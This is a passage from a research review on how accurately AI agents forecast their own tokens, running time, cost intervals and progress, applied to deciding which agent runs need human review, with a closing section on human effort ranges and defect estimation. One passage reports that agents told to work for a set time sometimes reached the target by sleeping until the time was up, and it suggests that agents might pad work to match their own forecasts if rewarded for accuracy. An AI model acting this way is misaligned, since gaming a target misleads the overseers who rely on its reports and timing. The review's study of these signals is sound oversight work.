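The paper has some evidence on whether runs that use many tokens are the ones that need review. Every model solved fewer of the issues that used more tokens. Among the four runs of a single issue, however, accuracy rose slightly from the run with the fewest tokens to the next and then levelled off. High token use is therefore a better sign of a hard task than of a failed attempt. If work on the payroll service uses twice the forecast tokens, the engineer learns something about how hard the work is, but not much about whether this run went wrong.

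### A cheap trial run

Smékal found that running a task once at low effort predicts its cost much better than asking about it. The method learns from four issues how much each description and effort level adds to the cost, and uses one run of the fifth issue to set the overall level. On a logarithmic scale:

predicted cost of a setting = cost of the trial run − usual premium of the trial's setting + usual premium of the new setting

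| Trial runs | Cost of trials | Median error | Budget needed to cover 90% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 161% | not given |
| 1 | $0.11 | 36% | 1.9 × prediction |
| 3 | $0.34 | 29% | 1.8 × prediction |
| 10 | $1.13 | 25% | 1.7 × prediction |

One trial raised the correlation with the cost of individual runs from 0.08 to 0.72. This isn't quite comparable with the 0.39 from Bai and colleagues, because the five issues' typical costs ranged from $0.11 to $1.16, and almost any measurement can separate tasks whose costs differ tenfold.

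A trial run is also an attempt at the task. The model solved most of these issues, so the trial will often produce a working fix, and then the company doesn't need a forecast for a second run. A trial makes more sense when the full run costs far more than the trial. The average run at maximum effort cost about five times as much as one at low effort.

### Forecasts of running time

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents how many minutes each of 222 tasks would take them, then timed separate runs with no deadline. The tasks came from 18 benchmarks and included science questions, office work, software projects and AI research.

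| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that were too high | 63% | 83% | 66% |
| Median forecast (minutes) | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Median running time (minutes) | 13 | 6 | 10 |
| Average ratio of forecast to running time | 1.3 | 3 | 1.4 |
| Typical miss, in either direction | 2.6× | 3.8× | 2.9× |
| Slope | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.12 |

The agents tended to overestimate, whereas people usually underestimate how long their own work will take, a tendency known as the planning fallacy. The slope of forecast against actual running time, on logarithmic scales, was 0.89. This means that a task that takes ten times as long gets a forecast 7.8 times as long, so the agents could broadly tell long tasks from short ones.

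These figures imply very wide intervals. Suppose the ratio of forecast to running time is lognormal, which fits Sol well because 82% of Sol's forecasts would then be too high. After correcting for each agent's average bias, a 90% interval has to run from about a seventh of the forecast to seven times the forecast for Fable 5.1 and Sol, and slightly further for Astra. For a corrected forecast of 77 minutes, the middle of the billing interval, that means 11 minutes to 9 hours instead of 40 to 150 minutes. A company whose tasks are more alike should need narrower intervals, but it would have to check its own logs to know how much narrower.

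Sol's misses are larger than Fable 5.1's almost entirely because its forecasts tend to be too high. Dividing them all by three would reduce its typical miss from 3.8 to about 2.6, the same as Fable 5.1's.

If running times vary between identical runs as much as costs did in Smékal's experiment, chance accounts for only about 6% of the squared error in these forecasts, measured on a logarithmic scale. The rest comes from the agent not knowing how long such a task usually takes it. This uncertainty is reducible in the sense used earlier, but a log of past running times would probably reduce it more than having an engineer read the code.

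### Similar tasks get similar forecasts

A slope near 1 is less reassuring for the twenty migrations than for a mixed set of tasks. An agent can get a good slope by recognising that a quiz question takes a minute and a research project takes hours, but that ability doesn't help with twenty jobs of the same kind.

In an earlier study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko used only tasks from ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a compiled copy. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 forecast about an hour and a half for most tasks, with slopes of 0.24 and 0.19. Opus 4.8's runs lasted 85 minutes on average, and 64% of its forecasts were within a factor of 1.5. GPT-5.5's runs lasted only 17.5 minutes on average, and 1% of its forecasts were that close. Opus 4.8 looked well calibrated, apparently because its usual forecast happened to be close to its usual running time.

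The models in the later test were newer, so they may be better at forecasting. A company can find out by calculating the slope for its own migrations alone.

In another early study, Claude Opus 5 and Sol forecast ProgramBench tasks from the task description, then with the documentation as well, and finally with a sandbox to explore. The extra material did not consistently reduce the error, and it made Sol's forecasts longer. This gives less reason to expect that an agent's range for a migration will improve once it has read the code.

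In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) found larger overestimates on shorter work. On 68 tasks that each needed a single response, such as writing a haiku or fixing a bug, GPT-5's estimates were typically 6.1 times too long and GPT-4o's 3.6 times. Two small open models tended to underestimate, and their estimates did not correlate significantly with the actual times. GPT-5 also completed six agent tasks, including building a landing page and refactoring old code, that each took about a minute. Its forecasts for these were between 6 and 26 times too long.

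### Which of two tasks takes longer

The engineer needs a ranking more than exact numbers, so agents would only need to tell which of two tasks takes longer. Garikaparthi found that models were almost always right on random pairs, but in many of these pairs one task took two to four times as long as the other. On 26 deliberately difficult pairs, the four models were right between 46% and 58% of the time, where guessing would score 50%.

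In 11 of those pairs, the task labelled easier took longer. For example, writing FizzBuzz, a beginner's programming exercise, took 4.7 seconds, while a simpler exercise in swapping two variables took 20.3 seconds. GPT-5 chose correctly in only 2 of these pairs. Random guessing would have a 3.3% chance of getting 2 or fewer right.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test covered four models, and if all four had guessed independently, the chance of at least one doing as badly as GPT-5 would be about one in eight. The other models scored close to 50% on these pairs. The way the pairs were selected also guarantees that anyone who judges duration by difficulty will fail, even if difficulty is a good guide in most cases, as the random pairs suggest. For the migrations, agents can probably pick out a service that will take four times as long as another but can't order services whose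 times differ by a fifth.

### Estimates afterwards and filled time

Agents can say fairly accurately how long a finished run took, but apparently only because they can look it up. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the three agents how long their own runs of 23 tasks had taken. When Sol could see the session's records, its estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. After the researchers removed timestamps and other clues, Sol was typically off by a factor of 5.4, and Fable 5.1 and Astra by about 2.6. Most of the error for Sol and Astra came from short science questions. Without those questions, the typical errors were factors of 1.4 to 2.0. An agent's memory therefore adds nothing to a company's own logs, and an agent can't learn much about its speed from a transcript without times.

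An agent can also make a time estimate accurate by adjusting how long it works. In their main experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told agents to work for a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, Sol in 39% and Fable 5.1 in 4%. The researchers read the transcripts of 49 of Astra's punctual runs on agent tasks. Near the end, Astra was still making progress in 11 of them, rechecking earlier work in 24, and sleeping until the time was up in 14. Rechecking may be useful, but asking for about 16 times as long left the score unchanged on nearly two-thirds of tasks.

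Agents may not treat their own forecasts the same way. In the early ProgramBench study, the agent wrote its forecast on the first line and then did the work in the same session, so it could have aimed for that figure. But GPT-5.5 forecast 72 minutes on average and stopped after 17.5, so it wasn't working to fill the time. Agents could start doing so if a developer rewarded accurate forecasts.

### Agent time and human time

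"How long will this take?" is ambiguous, because a migration that takes an agent 40 minutes might take an engineer two days. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko varied the question over 4,100 sessions and found that models distinguish between their own time and a person's. Claude Fable 5's estimates for a skilled professional were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. The gap was absent on short tasks and roughly tenfold on long ones. At the extreme, Fable 5 forecast that rebuilding LuaJIT, a fast version of the Lua programming language, would take it 8 hours and a human 4,000 hours. Changing "complete" to "finish" moved the answers by only about 10%.

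Experts' estimates of how long a task would take a person are also a poor guide to how many tokens an agent will use. On the SWE-bench issues, Bai and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.32 between the two. Of the issues that experts rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% took more tokens than the average issue rated at over an hour.

But human time may be more useful than either tokens or minutes for deciding what to review. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, estimate it from records of which models succeeded at which tasks. They give each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty b, and choose the values that best fit the records under this formula:

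chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The parameter a measures how sharply a task separates strong models from weak ones. On 170 tasks for which METR had human completion times, difficulty explained 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as many human minutes.

The tasks that take people longer are generally the ones that models fail, so human time is a much closer guide to the p in the review rule than the agent's own running time is. The engineer can't apply the method directly to a new migration, because it needs results from many models on the same task. Asking a language model to estimate the human time is easier but less accurate. When Liu and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, the estimates for GitHub issues were too close together. For cybersecurity challenges, the order was about right but the times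 were too long.

### Why tokens come out too low and minutes too high

The direction of the errors is puzzling, because an agent that expects too little work should underestimate both tokens and minutes. No agent in these studies estimated both for the same task, so the explanation has to come from comparing the studies.

The two errors may come from different generations of models. Bai and colleagues tested models from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to GPT-5.2, while the agents in *AgentTime* were newer. But a single model can make both errors, since GPT-5 underestimated its tokens in Bai's study and overestimated its time about sixfold in Garikaparthi's. The tasks also differed, as GPT-5's time forecasts were for work that took seconds or a minute. Task length alone is unlikely to explain the difference, though, because with a slope of 0.89, Sol's threefold overestimate would still be about 1.8-fold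 on tasks 100 times longer than its typical one.

Another explanation is that agents don't count the text they read again. At every turn, the agent sends the model the whole conversation so far. If that starts at s tokens and grows by g tokens a turn, the total input over K turns is:

input tokens = K × s + g × K × (K − 1) / 2

Suppose a conversation starts with s = 10,000 tokens and grows by g = 2,000 tokens each turn. After 60 turns, it contains 130,000 tokens, but the model has read 4.1 million. An agent that counts each piece of text once, rather than every time it is read, will forecast 32 times too few tokens. Even with the right formula, an agent that expects 30 turns instead of 60 will forecast 1.2 million tokens, which is 3.5 times too low. If each turn takes equally long, its time forecast will be about half the actual time. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) build this accumulation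 into a statistical forecaster in *TokenCast*. They found that agents' own 90% intervals for token use, given at the start of a task, contained the actual figure only 52.7% of the time.

The worse errors on input tokens fit this explanation, as does the worked example that a person wrote for Bai and colleagues' prompt. The example has the agent read files totalling about 130,000 tokens near the start, but use only 5,000 input tokens in the final clean-up stage. Since the whole conversation carries over, a single turn in that stage would use more than 130,000. The example shows how easily people make the same mistake, but it can't be the main cause of the models' errors, because they did worse without it. Rereading doesn't explain why the output forecasts were also too low, or why time forecasts are too high.

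Training text is the usual suspected cause of overestimated running times, because it is full of statements about how long jobs take people. If models start from human durations and don't shorten them enough, they will overestimate minutes, whereas tokens have no human equivalent. Garikaparthi's tests of reasoning effort are consistent with this explanation. GPT-5's typical overestimate fell from 7.8 times at minimal effort to 3.8 times at high effort, apparently because the runs became slower and closer to the durations it was forecasting. Qwen3-8B wrote three to five times as much when it reasoned first, and its estimates fell short by a larger factor.

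Those results show that the models don't account properly for their own speed. The source of their estimates is still unclear, because a model with any fixed belief about its speed would make the same errors. The different answers for "you" and "a skilled professional" rule out only the simplest explanation, that the model repeats the human figure.

A better test would ask one agent to forecast its turns, output tokens, total input tokens and minutes for the same set of issues. If its forecast is about right for turns but far too low for input tokens, rereading is the cause of the error. If its forecast is too low for turns but too high for minutes, the agent must be overestimating the time per turn. Some providers sell the same model at two speeds, and running it at both would show whether its forecasts change when it is told its speed.

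Without waiting for that experiment, the company could ask the agent only for a range of turns and use its own logs to convert turns into tokens and minutes. The agent would then not have to account for rereading or its own speed. In Smékal's solved runs, turns and cost had a correlation of 0.95 on logarithmic scales, so the conversion should lose little accuracy. No one has tested whether agents forecast turns better than tokens.

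## Intervals restated at every step of a run

A range given before a run has to allow for everything the agent doesn't yet know. Partway through, the agent has read the code, seen which tests fail and used a known number of tokens, so a new range should be more accurate. Lin and colleagues tested this in BAGEN by asking five models for a new range after every turn. Their experiment is the closest direct test of the intervals the engineer would use.

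### Replaying a recorded run

The researchers first let the model finish a run without interruption, recording the tokens used at each turn and whether the task succeeded. Then, for each turn except the last, they show the same model the conversation up to that point with a summary of its token use, and ask how many more tokens it will need. The model gives a lower and an upper bound or answers "impossible", meaning that it can't finish successfully within the limit in the prompt. A run of T turns yields T − 1 estimates, because nothing remains to forecast after the last turn.

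Suppose the company did this with the billing migration. After turn 20, the agent has used 600,000 tokens and forecasts that it will use 300,000 to 700,000 more. The recorded run used 1.5 million in total, so 900,000 remained and the range was too low. The agent never saw this forecast while working, so it couldn't have padded the work or stopped early to match it.

| Environment | Task | Limit | Runs per model |
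|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto targets in a grid | 2,500 tokens | 128 |
| Search-R1 | Answer questions that need several searches | 3,500 tokens | 128 |
| SWE-bench | Fix GitHub issues | 160 turns | 64 |
| Warehouse | Manage stock, shipping and credit for an electronics firm | Money, storage and time | 128 |

In Warehouse, the model gives a separate range for each of the three resources. A simulated business does not naturally pass or fail, so the researchers set a cash target and three limits for each recorded run so that half the runs met them.

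The number of estimates varies widely. Claude Opus 4.7 needed fewer than two turns for a typical Search-R1 question, so its 128 runs gave only about 100 estimates. On SWE-bench, some models had thousands, and the researchers sampled 512 per model.

### Most ranges were too low

The table shows how often the range contained the true remaining cost, counting only runs that succeeded.

| Model | SWE-bench | Search-R1 | Sokoban | Warehouse |
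|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30% | 23% | 46% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 37% | 45% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23% | 21% | 9% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 44% | 21% | 36% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7% | 0% | 11% | 17% |

The average of the twenty figures is 26%. Underestimates outnumbered overestimates for every model in every environment, at every stage of the run. The text that a model rereads at each turn may explain why agents underestimate their total tokens before a run, but it can't explain these underestimates, because BAGEN counts only the new tokens in each turn. The agents may have expected to need fewer turns than they did.

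Each model forecast its own runs, so these figures reflect both forecasting skill and how predictable the runs were. Qwen3-235B averaged 63 turns on SWE-bench and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 12, so Qwen had a harder forecasting task. A fairer comparison would have every model forecast the same runs. Lin and colleagues' published code can already do this, and its example commands have Qwen3-235B forecast runs by GPT-5.2 Instant. The same setup would suit a company that wants a second model to state the intervals.

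Lin and colleagues conclude that success at a task is only weakly related to forecasting its cost, with a correlation of about 0.35. In their results, the correlation between success rate and hit rate is 0.44 across the fifteen combinations that have a success rate. Much of this correlation comes from Qwen3-235B, which had the lowest success rate in all three environments and the lowest hit rate in two. Among the other four models, the more successful ones tended to have better hit rates on Sokoban and worse ones on SWE-bench. The company therefore can't assume that its best coding model will give the best ranges. But some of these differences could be due to chance. For example, the gap between the two Claude models on Search-R1 is only about two standard errors.

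In Warehouse, the researchers also compared the midpoints of the ranges with a straight-line extrapolation:

remaining cost = (cost so far / turns so far) × total turns − cost so far

If the firm has spent $400,000 after 4 of 11 turns, projecting its average spending per turn forward gives another $700,000. The models were usually more accurate than this formula for storage, especially early on, but the formula was often just as accurate for money. The formula also requires the total number of turns, which is fixed in Warehouse but unknown for a migration.

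### A hit rate without a confidence level

The prompts in the paper's appendix specify a range "as tight as possible while still covering the true remaining token budget" but no confidence level. This wording could mean 50%, 90% or complete certainty, so the low hit rates show that the ranges often miss the true value but do not measure calibration. Naming a level would probably have raised the hit rates a little, as it did in Qin and Andriushchenko's forecasting test.

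The paper's score for ranges also favours narrow ones. If R is the true remaining cost, a range that misses it scores 0, and a range from l to u that contains it scores:

max(0, 1 − (u − l)/R)

Suppose an agent assigns equal probability to every remaining token count between 50,000 and 150,000. The table compares three ranges it could give, using the BAGEN score (higher is better) and the interval score for a 90% interval (lower is better).

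| Range (thousands) | Chance of a hit | Average BAGEN score | Average interval score (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 to 150 | 55% | 0.30 | 258 |
| 60 to 150 | 90% | 0.14 | 100 |
| 55 to 145 | 90% | 0.12 | 95 |

The best range under the BAGEN score runs from about 96,000 to 150,000 and contains the true value only 54% of the time. The range leaves out the low values because the score divides the width by R, which penalizes the same width more when little work remains.

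Some of the published scores can't be right as described. No range can score more than 1 and every miss scores 0, so an average score can't exceed the hit rate. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro has an average score of 0.313 on Sokoban and a hit rate of 8.8%, and all five Warehouse scores are also higher than the corresponding hit rates. These scores must come from a different calculation or contain mistakes, so the hit rates are safer to use.

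### Training a model to give ranges

Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to forecast runs on an easier Sokoban puzzle. The model first learned, through supervised training, to copy target ranges built around the true remaining cost. It then produced its own ranges in reinforcement learning, where the reward was 1.8 times the BAGEN score, or 0.2 for correctly answering "impossible".

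| Training | Coverage | Median error of the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 66% |
| Supervised, targets of ±30% | 37% | 54% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 47% | 28% |
| Supervised, targets of ±1,000 tokens | 90–97% | 170–183% |

The last row shows that 47% is not a limit on coverage, although the paper describes it as one. The reward is a simpler explanation for the low coverage than the paper's conclusion that models lack the reasoning to do better. In the example above, even a forecaster who knew the exact distribution would choose a range with 54% coverage. The reinforcement learning still improved the forecasts, roughly halving the midpoint error.

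These targets are a problem for triage because they can't teach a model to give wider ranges when the remaining cost is harder to predict. A target of ±30% always has the same width on a logarithmic scale. A target of ±1,000 tokens can't start below 1, so when fewer than 1,000 tokens remain, it runs from 1 to the true cost plus 1,000. The large midpoint errors suggest that fewer than 1,000 tokens usually remained. Both widths depend only on the remaining cost, so an unpredictable position gets no wider a target than a predictable one with the same remaining cost. A company that trains its own forecaster would do better to use the interval score or quantile loss, which reward wider ranges where outcomes vary more.

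Training the same model on other tasks gave mixed results. Coverage reached 57% on Search-R1 and 79% on Warehouse, with median midpoint errors of 9% and 16%. On SWE-bench, only 53% of the trained model's answers were in a valid format, and none of its ranges contained the true value. Two other small models trained on Sokoban also had 0% coverage, although their average reward rose from almost nothing to about 0.15, which they earned by correctly answering "impossible".

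When Lin and colleagues moved trained models to a new task, the models kept only 17% to 36% of the reward they earned on the old one, and coverage was at most 10.5%. The company would therefore have to train a forecaster on its own runs, but the failure on SWE-bench, the task most like a migration, is discouraging.

Reinforcement learning failed completely without the supervised stage. In two versions of the experiment, the model learned to answer "impossible" every time. Half the positions in the Sokoban test were impossible, so this answer scores 0.1 on average, while the untrained model scored 0.021. In a third version, the model learned to give a single number instead of a range, which scores zero when the task is still possible.

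### Stopping when the agent answers "impossible"

The paper's practical result is a rule to end a run the first time the model answers "impossible", which doesn't use the width of the ranges. Lin and colleagues replayed the recorded runs and found that the rule would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model. They also found that 2.2% to 6.6% of estimates were false aborts, in which the model answers "impossible" during a run that would have succeeded, and that the rule would have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

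| Environment | Tokens saved in failed runs | Failed runs stopped | False aborts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 7–51% | 44 of 125 | 0 |
| Search-R1 | 0–19% | 41 of 251 | 2 |
| Sokoban | 11–48% | 172 of 398 | 15 |
| Warehouse | 42–91% | 293 of 320 | 545 |

Warehouse accounts for more than half of the stopped runs and 97% of the false aborts. Runs there counted as failed because they missed a target or limit that the researchers drew at random, sometimes one far out of reach, not because they had gone wrong in the ordinary sense.

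The false-abort rates also appear too low. The paper defines them as a share of the estimates from runs that would have succeeded. For Warehouse, however, it divides by about 1,280, the number of estimates from all 128 runs, and only half of those runs met their targets. With the correct denominator, GPT-5.2 Instant's rate doubles from 14% to about 28%. Each run has ten estimates, so the model's 176 false aborts must come from at least 18 of its 64 successful runs. Applying the abort rule at every turn gives a run that would have succeeded many chances to be aborted.

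The SWE-bench results are much more encouraging for the engineer, because every run the rule stopped had failed. But 81 of the 125 failed runs never triggered it in the sampled estimates. The rule also seems to catch runaway runs best. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it would have stopped 8 of the 20 failed runs (40%) but saved 45% of the tokens in all 20, so the stopped runs must have been longer than average. This is expected, because "impossible" means impossible within a token limit. An agent that has nearly used up its budget can work this out by subtraction, but one that has left out a permission check and thinks it has finished will see no problem.

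The alarm usually comes late as well. In failed runs, the models still judged success possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and most of the change in their judgments came in the last fifth of the run. Later judgments weren't always better than early ones. On a measure that gives equal weight to possible and impossible cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro's judgments on Sokoban were 22 points better over the whole run than after the first turn, but Qwen3-235B's on SWE-bench were 12.5 points worse.

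The company could use the same answer to call in the engineer instead of ending the run. If the alarm were false, the engineer would lose a few minutes to reading, but the company wouldn't lose a good migration. The engineer might also be able to rescue a run that the agent would have abandoned, though the BAGEN experiments don't test this.

### Ranges with a stated level

Ouyang and colleagues asked agents for a median and a 90% interval for their own token use. They compared these intervals with those from TokenCast, the researchers' statistical forecaster, on 48 tasks that they ran repeatedly with GPT-5.4.

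| | Coverage | Average width (tokens) | Average interval score (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, before the run | 53% | 354,000 | 3,335,000 |
| Agent, during the run | 77% | 232,000 | 942,000 |
| TokenCast, before the run | 82% | 753,000 | 1,548,000 |
| TokenCast, during the run | 91% | 379,000 | 574,000 |

The agent's coverage during the run is three times the average in BAGEN, but the studies differ in their models and how they counted tokens as well as in confidence level. When the true value fell outside the agent's range, it was on average about 315,000 tokens beyond it for ranges given before the run and about 154,000 for ranges given during the run.

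Part of this improvement comes from having less work left to forecast. A better test is to compare the agent with a baseline that always forecasts the median of past runs, whatever the task. On SWE-bench, the average error of the six models' own median forecasts was 12% to 22% lower than the baseline's before the run, but only 2% to 13% lower during it, even though the agents could see everything that had happened in the run so far. TokenCast's errors during the run were 30% to 54% lower than the baseline's.

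During a run, TokenCast relies mostly on simple facts, such as the length of the last request, the number of unfinished items on the agent's to-do list and the number of calls without progress. In one run that repaired a Python library, TokenCast's 90% interval for the total started at 105,000–334,000 tokens. It rose to 191,000–368,000 when a check failed at call 14, then narrowed to 212,000–299,000 after the agent found a workaround. The true total was 243,000. The failed check raised the central forecast by about one standard deviation of the original forecast, so a trigger set for large jumps would not have fired on this ordinary setback.

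After the workaround succeeded, the agent used another 92,000 tokens, 38% of the total, inspecting its changes and preparing to submit them. An agent that assumes the job ends when a test passes would leave these tokens out of its estimate, which could be one reason the ranges in BAGEN are low.

Asking the agent for frequent forecasts also uses many tokens. In a replay of GPT-5.4's SWE-bench runs, asking after every call used 1.2 to 1.3 times as many tokens as the work itself. TokenCast needed 33 milliseconds of computing per run. If the company wants ranges from the agent, it should probably ask only at a few points, such as after the agent has read the code and after the first full test.

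### Reports of progress and confidence

In other studies, agents estimate their progress or their chance of success without giving a range. The findings mostly agree that these estimates are least useful in the middle of a run, when a reviewer could still change the result.

*Last Step Matters* (2026) collected a confidence figure with each action in long web-research tasks. Halfway through a run, confidence averaged 77%, but only 31% of runs succeeded. Confidence predicted failure poorly until near the end. Two other ways of asking for confidence gave the same pattern for the one model tested.

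Small models in *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) estimated their progress at every step. Before the training that the paper proposes, their estimates were at most 1.9 percentage points higher in runs that succeeded than in runs that failed. Training widened the gap to between 6 and 32 points, so models can learn to give estimates that differ between successful and failed runs.

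Agents sometimes overestimate their progress and sometimes underestimate it. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), eight models that acted in physical or simulated settings overestimated how much they had completed by 11 to 22 percentage points in the later stages, which fits with BAGEN's low ranges. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) found mostly the opposite error in customer-service tasks, where agents had to end each message with a label for the current stage. GPT-5.5 and the older GPT-4.1 chose the correct label at least 87% of the time before they had changed anything and after they had finished, but no more than 12% of the time in between. Among the five models that did worst in the middle stage, 82% to 90% of the wrong labels there named an earlier stage.

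GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, was right every time in the middle of these tasks, once Wang and colleagues disregarded a formatting error. It was right only 48% of the time after finishing, when it kept reporting that work remained. The company should therefore check how a new model errs before using its progress reports, and shouldn't apply a correction worked out for an older model.

### What the released data could show about width

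BAGEN has the data to test the first link between width and error, but doesn't test it. It reports a correlation of 0.62 between hit rate and how adequate the widths were, but this compares different models and environments. The engineer needs to know whether a given model's estimates are worse when its ranges are wider. The paper also plots width, as a share of the total budget, against progress. That share can shrink simply because less work remains, so a drop is weak evidence that the model has become more certain.

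Lin and colleagues have released the recorded runs, the prompts with their true answers, and the models' predictions. Anyone could use these to run the test suggested earlier for news forecasts, which compares widths and errors on logarithmic scales. They would have to use the midpoint of each range in place of the median, because the BAGEN prompts didn't ask for a median.

The estimates from one run are not independent, and both interval width and error may change as the run progresses. The analysis should therefore use one estimate per run, for example the one after the fifth turn, or compare only estimates from the same turn. With 64 SWE-bench runs per model, the margin of error on a correlation would be about ±0.25. Combining all five models would reduce it to about ±0.11, small enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.3 from zero.

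The same files could test part of the second link, because they record which runs failed. If failed runs had wider ranges than successful ones at the same turn, width would be useful even where it predicted cost poorly. The analysis could also check whether the estimate rises suddenly before failure, and whether either signal helps predict failure beyond what the "impossible" answers already do. It couldn't show whether a reviewer would have saved the failed runs.

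A weak correlation would be inconclusive, because the prompts asked for tight ranges without specifying a confidence level. But the recorded runs make it fairly easy to try again. A researcher could prompt a model for a 90% interval at the same points in those runs, generating new forecasts without rerunning the tasks.

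## Records from software projects: effort ranges and counts of remaining defects

Software managers collected ranges from people long before AI agents existed, because knowing which estimates are uncertain helps them decide where to keep time in reserve. The human records also cover defects, whereas the tests of agents' intervals described so far cover only tokens, minutes, money and facts. Those tests therefore can't show whether the billing agent's range of 0 to 6 defects is reliable.

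### Effort ranges in real projects

Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken, in *Better Sure than Safe?*, searched more than 100 projects at six organisations for effort ranges that they could check. About 30% of the projects had a minimum and maximum for each activity, but only three had recorded the actual effort in enough detail to compare. Those three had ranges for 49 activities. The ranges had no formal confidence level, but effort outside them was supposed to be very unlikely. The actual effort fell within the range for 33%, 44% and 21% of the activities in the three projects.

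In 13 student projects, teams gave 90% ranges for about 195 activities. On average, 62% of the ranges contained the actual value. Relative to the estimates, the students' ranges were about twice as wide as the professionals'. The students' course had warned them about overconfidence, and nobody expected narrow ranges from beginners.

The researchers also gave 20 professionals the specification of a finished project that had taken about 2,400 hours. Only 2 of their 90% ranges contained that figure. This is weaker evidence than 20 forecasts of different projects, because one unusual project would make everyone miss. But the ranges also contradict one another. One developer expected 110 to 400 hours, while one manager expected 1,143 to 3,429. No outcome falls within more than 11 of the 20 ranges, so coverage couldn't have been above 55% however long the project had taken.

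The company could run the same check on its agents before any migration starts. If several models each give a 90% range for the billing service and no single running time falls within most of those ranges, at least some of them are too narrow.

### Whether people's widths followed their errors

In the industrial projects, Jørgensen and colleagues found that the ranges that contained the actual effort had a median width of 0.51 times the estimate, and the ranges that missed had a median width of 0.54. They concluded that interval width should not be used as an indicator of an estimate's accuracy. Their data leave some doubt about this because, as they note, hits and misses would also have similar widths if people widened their ranges for uncertain activities but made them all too narrow by the same factor.

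The correlations between width and error suggest the opposite: they were 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2 in the three industrial projects. But each project had fewer than 20 activities, so each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.5 or more. Combining all 49 activities would only reduce it to about 0.3. The data therefore can't rule out a correlation of 0.3, which is typical of the language models that predicted properties of molecules. The paper's formula for error gives overruns a positive sign and underruns a negative one. If the correlations were calculated with those signs, they measure whether wide ranges went with overruns, not whether they went with large errors in either direction.

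Widening the ranges to fix their coverage would have made them useless for planning. To cover 90% of outcomes, one project would have needed ranges with an average width of about 3 times the estimate, compared with the actual 0.35 times. For an activity estimated at 100 hours, that is a range about 300 hours wide instead of 35. The extra width matters less for triage, because the engineer only needs to rank the ranges by width.

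Ranges set by rule of thumb don't show which projects are risky, because every project at the same stage gets the same relative width. The team with the best range for the 2,400-hour project had added and subtracted half of its estimate. NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory suggested a range from half to double the estimate once the requirements were complete, with smaller factors at later stages.

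Jørgensen and colleagues cite an earlier study of software maintenance in which a model whose only input was whether a task was large or small predicted major unexpected problems better than the maintainers did. Size may also be a better predictor than an agent's intervals, so a review trigger based on those intervals should have to outperform one based on the size of the service.

### Why narrow ranges survive

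Managers may favor developers who give narrow effort ranges, even when those ranges contain the actual effort less often than wider ones. Jørgensen and colleagues showed 37 software professionals the records of two imaginary developers who had made identical best estimates for five tasks. Both developers also gave 90% ranges, but one's were much wider. The narrow ranges contained the actual effort for three of the five tasks, and the wide ones for four. Even so, 35 of the 37 preferred the developer with narrow ranges, and 29 thought that this developer knew more about the tasks.

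The wide ranges were the better choice in this case, with interval scores that add up to 79, compared with 118.5 for the narrow ones (lower is better). Preferring narrow ranges can be sensible in other cases, because a range can be correct but too wide to be useful.

One developer told the researchers that very wide ranges would look like a "total lack of competence". A similar pressure could affect language models trained on human ratings if the raters prefer confident answers, as these professionals did. The professionals were more tolerant of uncertainty expressed as a lower confidence percentage. In one comparison, two developers gave identical ranges, but one claimed 90% confidence and the other claimed 60%, which matched the results. Fifteen people preferred the first developer and 14 preferred the second.

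Feedback improves coverage slowly. In an experiment by Jørgensen and Teigen, 12 professionals gave 90% ranges for 30 completed maintenance tasks and learned the actual effort after each one. Coverage rose from 64% on the first ten tasks to 70% on the next ten and 81% on the last ten.

Gruschke and Jørgensen had less success in *Assessing Uncertainty of Software Development Effort Estimates*. Five students and ten professionals estimated small programming tasks and then completed them. Most were overconfident at the start and stayed that way, even though they saw their results immediately. Improvement seems to have required judging uncertainty with an explicit method instead of intuition, and even that was not always enough. Ordinary projects give people much less to learn from, as the search through 100 projects showed.

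### The planning fallacy

The planning fallacy, which Kahneman and Tversky named, persists even when people know that similar work has run late. In the best-known study, from 1994, Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students how long they would need to finish their theses. The students predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5, and only about 30% finished within the time they had predicted. When asked to assume that everything went as badly as it possibly could, they predicted 48.6 days on average, which was still about a week less than they took.

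Forgotten work may be one reason ranges miss. In the three industrial projects, where each range covered a single activity, actual effort fell below the minimum slightly more often than it rose above the maximum. In the 2,400-hour project, where each range covered all the work, all 18 ranges that missed were too low. Jørgensen and colleagues suspect that the difference arises because people can leave out activities when they estimate a whole project.

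Unlike people, agents asked for an estimate in minutes tend to overestimate, as the timing experiments showed. Adding the usual allowance for human optimism to an agent's forecast would therefore often make it worse.

### Estimating the defects nobody has found

Timesheets don't record how many defects remain, so some companies compared the number found in a review with their past average. But a low number could mean either good code or a careless review. *Capture-recapture*, which biologists use to estimate the size of animal populations, is meant to distinguish these cases. Biologists catch, mark and release some animals, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

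Suppose two reviewers check the billing migration separately. One finds 12 defects and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The first reviewer found 60% of the second reviewer's defects. If the first reviewer also found 60% of all the defects, the total is 12 / 0.6 = 20.

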